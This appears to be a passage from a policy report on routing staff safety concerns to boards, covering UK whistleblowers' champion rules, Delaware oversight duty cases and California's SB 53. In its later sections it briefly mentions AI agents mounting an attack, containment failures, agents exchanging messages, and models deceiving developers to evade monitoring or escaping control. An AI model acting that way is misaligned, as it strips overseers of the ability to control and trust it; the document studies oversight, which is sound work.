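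Of the 44 respondents who commented on the role, 28 supported it and five opposed it. Many of the opponents argued that it was unnecessary because the whole board was already responsible for overseeing whistleblowing. They worried that other senior people would pay less attention once one person had the job. The PRA replied that naming one director does not relieve the others of their legal duties, and that the whole board has to consider the annual report and decide whether to act on it. This answers the legal point but does not settle whether busy directors would leave the subject to the named director in practice.

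A more common complaint was that the tasks were wrong for a non-executive director, whose job is to oversee management rather than do its work. A champion who wrote the annual report, for instance, could be assessing their own performance. Several respondents also thought direct approaches from staff were unrealistic in a large firm and could create conflicts of interest. Others objected that the champion would be too remote to reassure anyone.

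The FCA kept the champion but made the role entirely non-executive. The champion now oversees the preparation of the annual report but does not have to write it. The FCA also deleted the guidance that the champion should be open to direct approaches, and said instead that the champion does not need a day-to-day role in handling disclosures. If an employee writes to the champion, the champion has to "consider an appropriate course of action", which could just mean passing the message to the compliance department. The FCA also dropped a proposal that firms track whistleblowers to see whether they suffered for speaking up, after respondents warned that the tracking could expose them.

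A director who has helped decide a case cannot impartially judge whether the firm handled it well, so there is good reason to keep the champion away from cases. But the change also removed the only part of the plan that offered employees a route to a director. The panel that represents consumers to the FCA had objected that the proposals left too much to firms' discretion, and asked for more standard procedures and periodic supervision (FSCP, 2015).

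Under the final rules, the champion is responsible for ensuring and overseeing the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing policies and procedures, including those against retaliation. The FCA does not define these three words, but a conscientious champion would presumably check that staff follow the written procedure, that people accused in a report cannot influence its handling, and that serious concerns lead to action. The champion should have enough authority, information and resources for the role, including access to independent legal advice. A champion can work from abroad, and a corporate group can appoint one person to cover several of its companies.

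### Personal responsibility in banks and insurers

In banks, the role has legal force because of the Senior Managers regime, which the UK introduced in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. Regulators had often found it hard to penalise individual executives after the crisis because responsibility for decisions was spread across committees. The regime therefore requires banks to assign certain responsibilities to named people in advance.

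A regulator must approve a person as fit and proper before they take up a permanent senior management role. The bank must then assign each responsibility on the regulators' lists to one or more of these approved people, and the FCA's list includes acting as whistleblowers' champion. A statement of responsibilities records what each senior manager is accountable for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but must prove that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The penalties include a public reprimand, a fine and a ban from working in the industry.

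Suppose a bank's compliance department has been closing reports about one profitable trader without investigating them. If the champion never asked to see a sample of closed files, the regulator could argue that a reasonable champion would have. Senior managers must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. A champion who finds that colleagues are suppressing a serious report may therefore have to disclose it, even if the rest of the board disagrees.

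The regime covers few non-executive directors, mainly the chair of the board, the chairs of its main committees and the senior independent director. The champion therefore usually already has one of the busiest part-time jobs on the board, and respondents objected to this workload in 2015. UK whistleblowing law may not protect the champion. According to Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026), campaigners and others are still seeking protection for groups that include non-executive directors.

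The FCA's rule is looser for insurers than for banks. A bank has to allocate the role through the Senior Managers regime, while an insurer must appoint "a director or senior manager" as champion under SYSC 18. Read literally, this lets an insurer choose an executive. The FCA expects both kinds of firm to choose a non-executive director if they have one, but this is guidance rather than a rule. In practice the difference is smaller, because the PRA also requires insurers to make a senior manager responsible for overseeing whistleblowing. The champion's duties are the same at banks and insurers.

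### The Barclays letters

The regime's best-known whistleblowing case began three months after the first champions took office. In June 2016, members of Barclays' board received anonymous letters about a recently hired senior employee. The letters also criticised the chief executive, Jes Staley, for his role in the hiring. Staley had worked with the man before and regarded the letters as an unfair attack. He asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first one, but dropped the request after colleagues told him it was not appropriate. In July he mistakenly came to believe he was now free to pursue it, and told the team to try again. The team got help from a US law enforcement agency but did not identify the author.

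The board learned of this in early 2017, after an employee raised concerns, and hired an outside law firm to investigate. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. Because the letter was partly about him, he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. They did not find that he had acted dishonestly. He kept his job, but Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators also required the bank to report to them each year on how it handled whistleblowing, with personal attestations from the senior managers responsible. In December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million.

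Little is publicly known about the champion's part in these events. Barclays had to have a champion from 7 March 2016, but most of SYSC 18 did not take effect until 7 September. When Staley was looking for the author, the champion's formal task was to oversee preparations for the new rules. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a champion with full responsibilities would have stopped him. The regulators took no public action against the champion, and no champion is known to have been penalised for failing in the role. They fined Staley under a general standard of conduct that applied to him as a senior manager.

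The letters were sent to directors but still reached the person they criticised, and the bank's security staff followed his instruction to identify the author even though colleagues had already warned him. About six months passed before the board found out. An AI company's chief executive could try to find an author in a similar way, since the company's security staff can usually search its email and access logs. The Barclays case suggests that a champion should have a standing right to be told of any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter, which SYSC 18 does not explicitly provide.

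### The FCA's 2018 review and its own chair

In November 2018 the FCA published a review of whistleblowing arrangements at a sample of retail and wholesale banks. The FCA concluded that the banks had made progress since the rules took effect, but asked them to improve areas such as training and the documentation of investigations. A review like this can show whether a bank has procedures and whether its champion understands the job, but this one did not measure whether serious concerns reached directors sooner than before 2016. Measuring that would require tracing individual reports through each bank.

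More recent figures suggest that some firms' arrangements still work badly. The FCA received 333 whistleblowing reports between April and June 2026, according to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026), and about 6.3% of them (around 21) included allegations about a firm's own whistleblowing systems. These are only allegations, and some may concern firms that SYSC 18 does not bind, so they cannot show how common the problem is among large banks.

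The FCA has also broken its own confidentiality rules. A former employee emailed its chair, Ashley Alder, in December 2023 and March 2024 about what they saw as opaque hiring practices. Alder forwarded the emails to colleagues without the sender's consent and with their identity visible, as Personnel Today reported, and a second former employee then made similar claims. Richard Lloyd, the FCA's senior independent director, reviewed the two cases and found that Alder "did not follow the policy to the letter". Lloyd also found that Alder had wanted someone to act on the concerns if appropriate, and had believed there was no realistic prospect of harm to the senders. Alder refused to resign and called the policy impractical.

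Lloyd sat on the board that Alder chaired, so his review was not fully independent. Even on his account, the case shows a practical problem with writing directly to a director. The staff a chair consults may know the sender or work with the people in the complaint. A director who accepts reports needs at least one adviser outside the management chain who can read them, and a rule that the sender's name is removed before they are shared.

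The FCA's treatment of people who report to it is also disputed. In October 2026 a cross-party group of MPs called for an independent investigation after the death of a whistleblower, Simon Andriesz, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026). The group criticised an earlier internal survey in which the FCA approached 68 of 1,041 whistleblowers and received 21 replies. The FCA responded that it had given feedback on all 1,252 reports it closed last year, and that 42% had led to direct action to reduce harm. It has asked one of its non-executive directors to review the Andriesz case and expects to share any findings in early 2027.

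### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The main requirements of SYSC 18 have barely changed since 2016. The latest amendment, in January 2026, updated a list of other laws with similar reporting duties. The larger changes are to the Senior Managers regime, which the government wants to make cheaper for firms.

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) set out a first round of reforms in April. Most reduce paperwork. For example, a firm now has up to six months to notify the regulator of changes to a manager's statement of responsibilities. None abolishes the whistleblowers' champion, and FCA guidance from the same month states that a non-executive director should normally hold the role.

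In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government announced a second round of changes that could go further. It would let regulators name senior roles that a firm can fill by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. People in those roles would still be subject to the rest of the regime. The change needs an act of Parliament, and the regulators have not decided which roles it would cover. If it covered the committee chairs who usually serve as champions, a regulator would no longer vet these chairs in advance but could still penalise them afterwards.

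A separate government consultation, opened on 12 October 2026, could extend some of these ideas beyond finance. It asks whether private employers with 50 or more staff should have a legal duty to run effective whistleblowing procedures and face civil penalties if they do not. According to Legal 500's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), one version would resemble EU law, with an impartial person to handle reports, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. A lighter version would follow the FCA's approach, requiring employers to assess reports properly and give feedback where appropriate. HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) notes that the consultation also asks whether the wrongdoing that workers can report with legal protection adequately covers risks from AI. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review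 of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026) says the government is expected to respond later that year.

Either version would probably apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and to other developers with large UK offices. But a concern still wouldn't necessarily reach the board, because the impartial person in the EU version could be a mid-level employee, and the government could copy the FCA's rules on procedures without requiring firms to appoint a champion.

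### What an AI company could copy

A company can appoint a champion voluntarily, and *The whistleblowers' champion*, a guide to the UK rules by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a number of the firm's clients were doing so. An AI developer's board could do the same by resolution. It could adopt the FCA's broad definition of a concern, let the champion inspect any closed file, and pay for independent advice. The FCA's guidance mentions legal advice, but a champion at an AI company would also need technical advice, because the hardest question will often be whether an evaluation result shows what management claims.

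The UK commission preferred the chairman for this role, but at Anthropic and Meta the chair is part of management and would be checking how the company handles complaints about its top executives. An independent director would be a better choice, ideally one who also sits on the committee that oversees safety.

An annual board report would also be too slow for a developer that may release several models a year. Its champion would need the power to take a single urgent concern to the whole board before a launch. SYSC 18 neither requires nor forbids giving the champion that power.

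The threat of a personal penalty is much harder to reproduce. No AI regulator approves the directors of AI companies, reads their board reports on request or can ban them for neglecting a staff warning. If a champion's role rests only on a board resolution, the board can remove the champion with another resolution, perhaps after they ask awkward questions. A bank's board can also replace its champion, but it has to appoint a successor, and the regulators will want to know why the first one left.

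Describing the role publicly could create some of the missing pressure. If a listed developer told investors that an independent director oversaw its reporting channel, but that director had never seen a file, the company might face the same securities claims as it would for giving a false account of its safety tests. But it could avoid that risk by describing the role vaguely or not at all.

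## Delaware law on directors' duty to hear of safety problems

Shareholders of an AI company can sue its directors under Delaware law for neglecting staff warnings, although no regulator can fine the directors for this. Delaware directors have an oversight duty, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to maintain a system for learning of serious risks and to heed what they learn. Directors who breach this duty may have to compensate the company for its losses. Judges developed the duty case by case, and none of the leading cases involved AI.

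### Caremark and the two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International provided medical treatment outside hospitals. It paid doctors under contracts, and some of them referred patients to it. Prosecutors alleged that some of the payments were illegal kickbacks. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff responsible, and the parties agreed to settle. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair, which required estimating how strong the claims were.

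In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that directors may assume their staff are honest but cannot supervise a company without timely information, so they must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to provide it. He left it to the board to decide how detailed the system should be.

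Caremark's directors had done this. They had a committee for ethics and audit, an outside auditor who had found no material weaknesses, and a confidential hotline on which staff had to report illegal conduct. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that changed little. He thought only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith, and he defended this high bar partly by arguing that a lower one would discourage capable people from becoming directors.

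The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Either way, the shareholder has to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. A director who reads about a failed safety test and too readily accepts management's explanation is at worst negligent, but one who understands that the test revealed a serious breach of the law and deliberately does nothing may be acting in bad faith.

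This distinction matters because most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can protect them from paying damages for bad faith, which the courts treat as disloyalty to the company.

### Food safety at Blue Bell

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) strengthened the duty. The case concerned Blue Bell, a large US ice-cream maker. In 2015, its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its staff.

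Inspectors had been finding problems such as dripping pipes at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. The company's products or plants tested positive for listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about these results, but the shareholder's complaint alleged that the directors heard nothing about them. Managers did tell the board good news, including that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In February 2015 Texas health officials told the company that they had found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and did not discuss the finding.

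The lower court dismissed the shareholder's claim against Blue Bell's directors. The company had sanitation manuals, outside audits and government inspections, so the judge thought the shareholder was complaining about how well the monitoring system worked, not whether one existed. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, disagreed, because these arrangements informed managers rather than directors. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream, and said a board that made no effort to learn about it could be acting in bad faith.

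The Supreme Court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed the complaint's factual allegations were true. The parties later settled for $60 million.

By Strine's reasoning, a staff hotline that reports only to the compliance department would not count as a board-level system. But a board can meet the standard without hearing from staff. A committee that receives regular safety reports from management would probably be enough, even if those reports omit every staff complaint. Strine also stressed that the court was not judging how effective a board's system had been. He cited an earlier case in which defects in General Motors cars had killed customers, but a judge dismissed a claim against the directors because the company had a system for reporting risks to its board.

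### Boeing and complaints from inside the company

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software reacted to faulty sensor data by pushing the planes' noses down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes her decision as one of several in which a product-safety disaster exposed independent directors to possible personal liability.

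Zurn found much the same gaps at Boeing as Strine had found in the earlier case. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and managers decided when to tell them about it. The board also had no means of receiving safety complaints from inside the company, such as the one Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, made to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018. Pierson warned that exhausted workers and pressure to meet deadlines were putting safety at risk, and he recommended halting production.

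The decision is about as close as Delaware law has come to requiring a route from staff to the board. But the missing route was one of several gaps, and Zurn did not hold that its absence alone would breach the duty. A board with a safety committee and regular reports from management might well have won without such a route. It is also unclear whether the route would have prevented the crashes, since Pierson's warning concerned the factory and the fatal flaw was in the design.

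The shareholders also had a plausible claim that the directors had ignored a warning, the first crash. The board first held a call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The complaint alleged that directors treated the crash mainly as a threat to Boeing's reputation and business. One director later told journalists that the board had promptly considered grounding the aircraft, but the board's records did not support this. Zurn treated such statements as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

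In both cases the shareholders built their claims from records they had demanded from the company. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a law firm's commentary, advises boards to document their safety oversight for this reason. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to see records. Shareholders can usually still get minutes and papers that went to the board, but emails are now harder to get. If a screener closes a warning before it reaches the board, the board's papers will not mention it. Gaps in these records helped the shareholder at Blue Bell because the minutes contained almost nothing about food safety, but a missing warning would prove much less at an AI developer whose minutes record a safety briefing every quarter.

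### What the Boeing settlement changed

Boeing's directors agreed to settle in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing. Carrier Management reports that the settlement was worth $237.5 million to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware. Insurers paid all of it, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*, so the directors paid nothing themselves, unlike Jes Staley in the Barclays case.

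The settlement also required Boeing to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, publish a safety report every year, and ensure that at least three directors had relevant expertise, according to Carrier Management and Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. Boeing also had to create an ombudsperson programme lasting at least five years. An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns outside the normal chain of command.

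Accounts differ on which employees could use it. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* describes a channel for employees with safety concerns. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* describes a narrower one, for engineers who work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing employs these engineers to check that aircraft meet FAA rules. Boeing's later description, quoted in Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024), supports the narrower reading. Other staff have a general reporting system called Speak Up.

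The lawsuit was partly about the lack of a route to directors, but the ombudsperson it produced reports to an executive, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer. Boeing has since created a separate route through internal safety boards, which it set up in 2023. These boards can take a risk to the chief executive and the board's safety committee "if appropriate", according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*, but company staff decide when it is.

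There is little public evidence that the ombudsperson made staff more willing to speak up. Boeing appointed Mark Fava, an aviation lawyer, to the job in June 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A month later, an expert report for the FAA found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers (Koenig 2024, *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report*). Employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without fear of retaliation. These appear to be largely the people the ombudsperson was supposed to help. A union of Boeing engineers said its members had long reported the same disconnect (IFPTE, *SPEEA Welcomes FAA Report on Boeing Safety Culture; Calls for Change*).

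More encouragingly, Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) states that staff made 220% more reports through Speak Up in 2024 than in 2023. Greater trust in the system could explain the increase, but so could Boeing's improvements to the reporting tool and the attention the blowout had drawn to safety. The figure doesn't cover the ombudsperson's separate channel or show how many reports reached directors.

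### Lower fines when compliance officers report to the board

Allen cited the US Sentencing Guidelines as one reason for directors to want good information. Federal judges consult these guidelines when setting fines for companies convicted of crimes. Since 2010 the guidelines have also given companies a reason to let their compliance officers report directly to the board.

A convicted company receives a culpability score that starts at five points, and a higher score means a larger fine. An effective compliance programme takes off three points. A company with 2,000 employees whose senior executives took part in the crime would typically score nine, for a minimum fine of 1.8 times a base amount. With the three-point credit, the minimum would fall to 1.2 times that amount, a third less.

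A company normally loses this credit if its senior executives were involved in the crime. It can keep the credit if four conditions hold: the person who runs the compliance programme reports directly to the board or one of its committees; the programme detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to; the company promptly told the government; and nobody who runs the programme took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

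To qualify as reporting directly, the compliance officer must have express authority to speak to the directors in person, including promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about how the programme is working. The officer can therefore go to the board without the chief executive's permission. An ordinary employee does not have this access and still depends on the officer's judgement.

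The incentive is weaker for AI safety than for fraud or bribery because it applies only to federal crimes. An executive who releases a model without finishing its safety tests may not have committed one. A developer could still use the same arrangement for safety by authorizing whoever screens staff concerns to take any of them to the board.

### Would a court treat AI safety as central?

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their directors have the oversight duty. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have long been Delaware corporations too, though several large companies have recently reincorporated elsewhere. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies block oversight suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares. At SpaceX, a 3% stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

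No Delaware court appears to have decided whether model safety is "mission critical" for an AI developer. The argument that it is seems strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on a small number of models and publicly describe safety as part of their purpose. Either company could lose its customers after a serious accident, as Blue Bell did after its listeria outbreak. The argument is harder to make for Alphabet or Amazon, which have large businesses that could survive a failed model. But Boeing also had other businesses, so a product's safety can be mission critical even when the company doesn't depend on that product alone.

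A bigger obstacle is that oversight claims have mostly concerned breaches of law. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed government safety rules. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds over the hacking of its software, although the board's committees had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company. But the complaint did not show that the directors had let the company break the law or had otherwise acted in bad faith, and he was reluctant to hold them liable for failing to manage a business risk.

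AI developers could have relied heavily on this reasoning a few years ago, when few laws dealt with severe risks from models. California's SB 53 has weakened the reasoning by legally requiring some safety practices, and the quarterly summaries it requires could put directors on notice of specific problems. A concern that the company is breaking its published safety framework could now be about legal compliance, though a concern that the framework is too weak would still look like a disagreement about business risk.

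The July attack by OpenAI's agents illustrates another difficulty. Shareholders could not easily claim that OpenAI had no system for informing directors, because it has a safety committee that receives briefings. They would need evidence that directors knew of earlier containment failures and deliberately ignored them. If managers never told the directors about those failures, the directors might escape liability. The duty therefore penalises boards that set up no way to hear of safety problems, but once a basic system exists, directors have little legal reason to ask for more detail.

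In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers, like directors, have an oversight duty, which covers their own area and includes reporting serious warnings upward. An executive in charge of safety who knowingly suppressed a staff report could therefore be liable to the company. A junior employee who screens reports but is not an officer would probably not have this duty.

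### Public benefit status and who can sue

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so the interests their directors must balance include those of people the company's conduct materially affects. A director who wants to spend money investigating a safety concern, or delay a launch because of one, can therefore defend the decision without showing that it will raise profits. OpenAI's directors have an even stronger defence because the terms of the 2025 restructuring require them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues.

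This status does much less to help outsiders enforce safety. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's conduct affects them. A person harmed by a model may have other claims against the company, but cannot sue its directors for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can do that. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, so the usual protection from damages applies.

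The threshold does not appear to apply to an ordinary oversight claim, which any shareholder can try to bring on the company's behalf. The shareholder must generally have owned shares when the alleged failure happened, so someone who first bought Anthropic shares on 19 November could not sue over a warning the board ignored in October. They must also ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors have conflicts. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court initially dismissed some of the claims because it found that seven directors had conflicts and the shareholder needed eight.

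OpenAI's structure makes this duty harder to enforce, because the Foundation, whose board runs the safety committee, has no shareholders. Investors in the company could sue its directors, but not for failures in their work for the Foundation. The state attorneys general are the main parties who can pursue those failures.

The oversight duty does not let employees sue as employees when the company ignores their warnings, and it does not entitle them to a hearing, a reply or protection from retaliation. Many AI company employees own shares, however, and as shareholders they could ask for board papers and bring a claim. Unexercised options would not be enough, and private companies often ask staff to give up the right to inspect records when they receive shares. Any damages would go to the company, and a court would normally award them only after the company had suffered a loss.

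The duty may be more useful to an employee before anything goes wrong. If an employee writes to the directors about a specific breach of the law, the directors will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. A vague message about safety culture would do little, because a court would have to find that the directors understood the danger and chose to ignore it. Even after a specific warning, the directors would probably meet their duty by asking management to investigate and accepting a reassuring reply, unless they had reason to think the reply was false.

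## California's SB 53 and other rules for frontier developers

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to share certain safety reports from staff, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The audit-committee rule and the UK champion rules don't require this, and a Delaware board can meet its oversight duty without reading any staff complaints.

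The duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two main parts. One, in the Business and Professions Code, sets out what developers must publish and report to the state. The other adds whistleblowing provisions to the Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had asked for.

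### Who may report, and about what

Most of the new rights belong to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who notices that nobody ran the test may not.

The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

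- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

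The publishing part of the Act has a narrower definition, which counts stolen weights only if someone is hurt. The wider wording in the Labor Code could cover many more staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing access to the weights. On a narrow reading, only the team that deals with catastrophic risks would qualify, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

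Companies have to decide which employees they consider covered sooner than that, because they must notify those employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or in writing once a year. A company that sends written notices has to choose who gets one, and an employee who received one would have good evidence of being covered.

A covered employee can report that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting a fall in the company's share price. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful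 human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Some grave dangers fall outside this definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, at any scale, and lawful activity by the federal government. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the government exclusion, citing the harm that lawful atomic bomb tests did in Nevada.

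The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 would have had trouble meeting this test. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but the team would have needed reason to foresee an attack that could do more than $1 billion of damage, and the messages alone probably did not provide that reason.

A covered employee can also report a breach of the Act's publishing and reporting rules, with no minimum level of harm required. Examples include making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and failing to follow the company's own published framework. Employees who are not covered can report these breaches too, because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The product engineer would therefore be protected for reporting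 a skipped test if the framework required it, but perhaps not for reporting that the model was dangerous.

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee whose job includes investigating or fixing such problems. It does not mention the press or directors. A non-executive director is not an employee, so someone who writes to one has to argue that the director has authority over them. The whole board plainly has that authority, but the argument is weaker for a single director, who cannot give orders to staff. It is weaker still at OpenAI, whose safety committee belongs to the Foundation rather than to the company. No court appears to have ruled on this. An employee who also files the concern through the company's internal channel takes less risk.

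### The anonymous channel and the quarterly file

A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and what it has done in response, so it needs a two-way channel to reach anonymous reporters. A company could write "still under review" every month, but the reporter would at least know that the case was open and could decide whether to go to the Attorney General.

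The company must share the "disclosures and responses" of this process with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. The wording suggests that they must receive the reports themselves, whereas a UK bank can give its board a table of totals once a year. The rule makes no exception for reports that a screener has closed. A screener who thinks a danger is imaginary can end the investigation, but the company must still include the report in that quarter's disclosures, because the test is what the employee believed in good faith.

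A screener can still keep a report out of the file by deciding that the Act does not apply to it. The screener could say that the writer is not a covered employee, though the company can hardly know this if the report is anonymous. The screener could more easily say that the report does not allege a catastrophic risk. If a researcher writes only "this model isn't ready", the screener can treat the message as a technical disagreement. The researcher can avoid this by using the Act's own terms and naming the part of the framework that the company broke.

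The quarterly updates do not ensure that the board has an accurate overview of employees' concerns, although the Institute for Law & AI writes that they do. The Act does not specify who compiles the updates, so a manager could write the company's response to a complaint about that manager's own decision. It also does not require directors to discuss the updates or act on them.

The schedule is also slow. If "quarter" means a calendar quarter, a company could share one file with its directors on 2 January and the next on 30 June. An employee who reported a danger on 3 January might wait almost six months for the directors to hear of it, and the company could release the model in the meantime. SB 53 allows a company to inform its directors earlier but does not require it to, even when a launch is days away. Anthropic's policy also provides for quarterly updates.

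When a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share the report does not apply to that person. Read literally, this exception does not forbid anyone from showing them the report. It also applies only if the reporter accuses someone. A researcher may know that someone skipped a test but not who decided to skip it, and the report would then go to every officer, including the one responsible. If the report accuses the chief executive, the other officers still receive it, and most of them work for the chief executive.

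The Act may also send the file to the wrong board. It requires the file to be shared with the officers and directors "of the large frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model. A parent company's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, but the Act does not mention the parent's directors. At Google or xAI, the file could therefore go to the board of a subsidiary, which may consist of executives, and never reach the non-executive directors of Alphabet or SpaceX. The problem is smaller at OpenAI because its two boards have mostly the same members. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a member of it, have no vote on the company's board. If the company is the developer, SB 53 does not entitle either of them to see the file.

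### Weak points in the protection

SB 53 does not define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees might avoid a channel run by in-house lawyers, who represent the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The law does not prohibit either arrangement. It also has no rule on confidentiality for employees who give their names and no deadline for finishing an investigation.

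Limiting the channel to covered employees also weakens anonymity, because fewer people could have written a given report. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies could often identify the author, and notes that the Act does not explicitly bar them from trying. UK regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays for trying to identify an anonymous author, but California has no regulator with similar power over AI executives. A developer can make authors harder to identify by opening the channel to all staff. The Institute believes section 1102.5 would protect non-covered employees who used the channel to report a breach of law.

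Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Suppose a researcher misreads an evaluation log and honestly reports a catastrophic danger that a careful colleague would have ruled out. The researcher was entitled to use the channel, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

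Luskin argues that this standard is stricter than those in most whistleblower laws. The Institute for Law & AI considers it favourable to employees and consistent with existing California law. The Institute seems right about the standard itself, because an employee needs reasonable grounds, not proof that the danger is real. But it is hard to have reasonable grounds for believing that a new kind of system could kill or injure more than 50 people, because specialists disagree about such estimates.

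The Act mostly excludes contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, but some may still qualify as employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to check the practices of their contractors and service providers, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. A person who works full-time for one developer on a long contract would have the best case for coverage.

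Outside evaluation firms are in a worse position. Legislators removed protection for them at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. If a developer ignores a firm's warning, a confidentiality agreement can prevent the firm from taking it to the developer's board. Yet the firm's staff may understand a model's dangers as well as any covered employee, and their careers do not depend on the developer in the same way.

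### What a breach costs

California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Fines for breaching the publishing rules are capped at $1 million, which is still less than a day's revenue for the same company.

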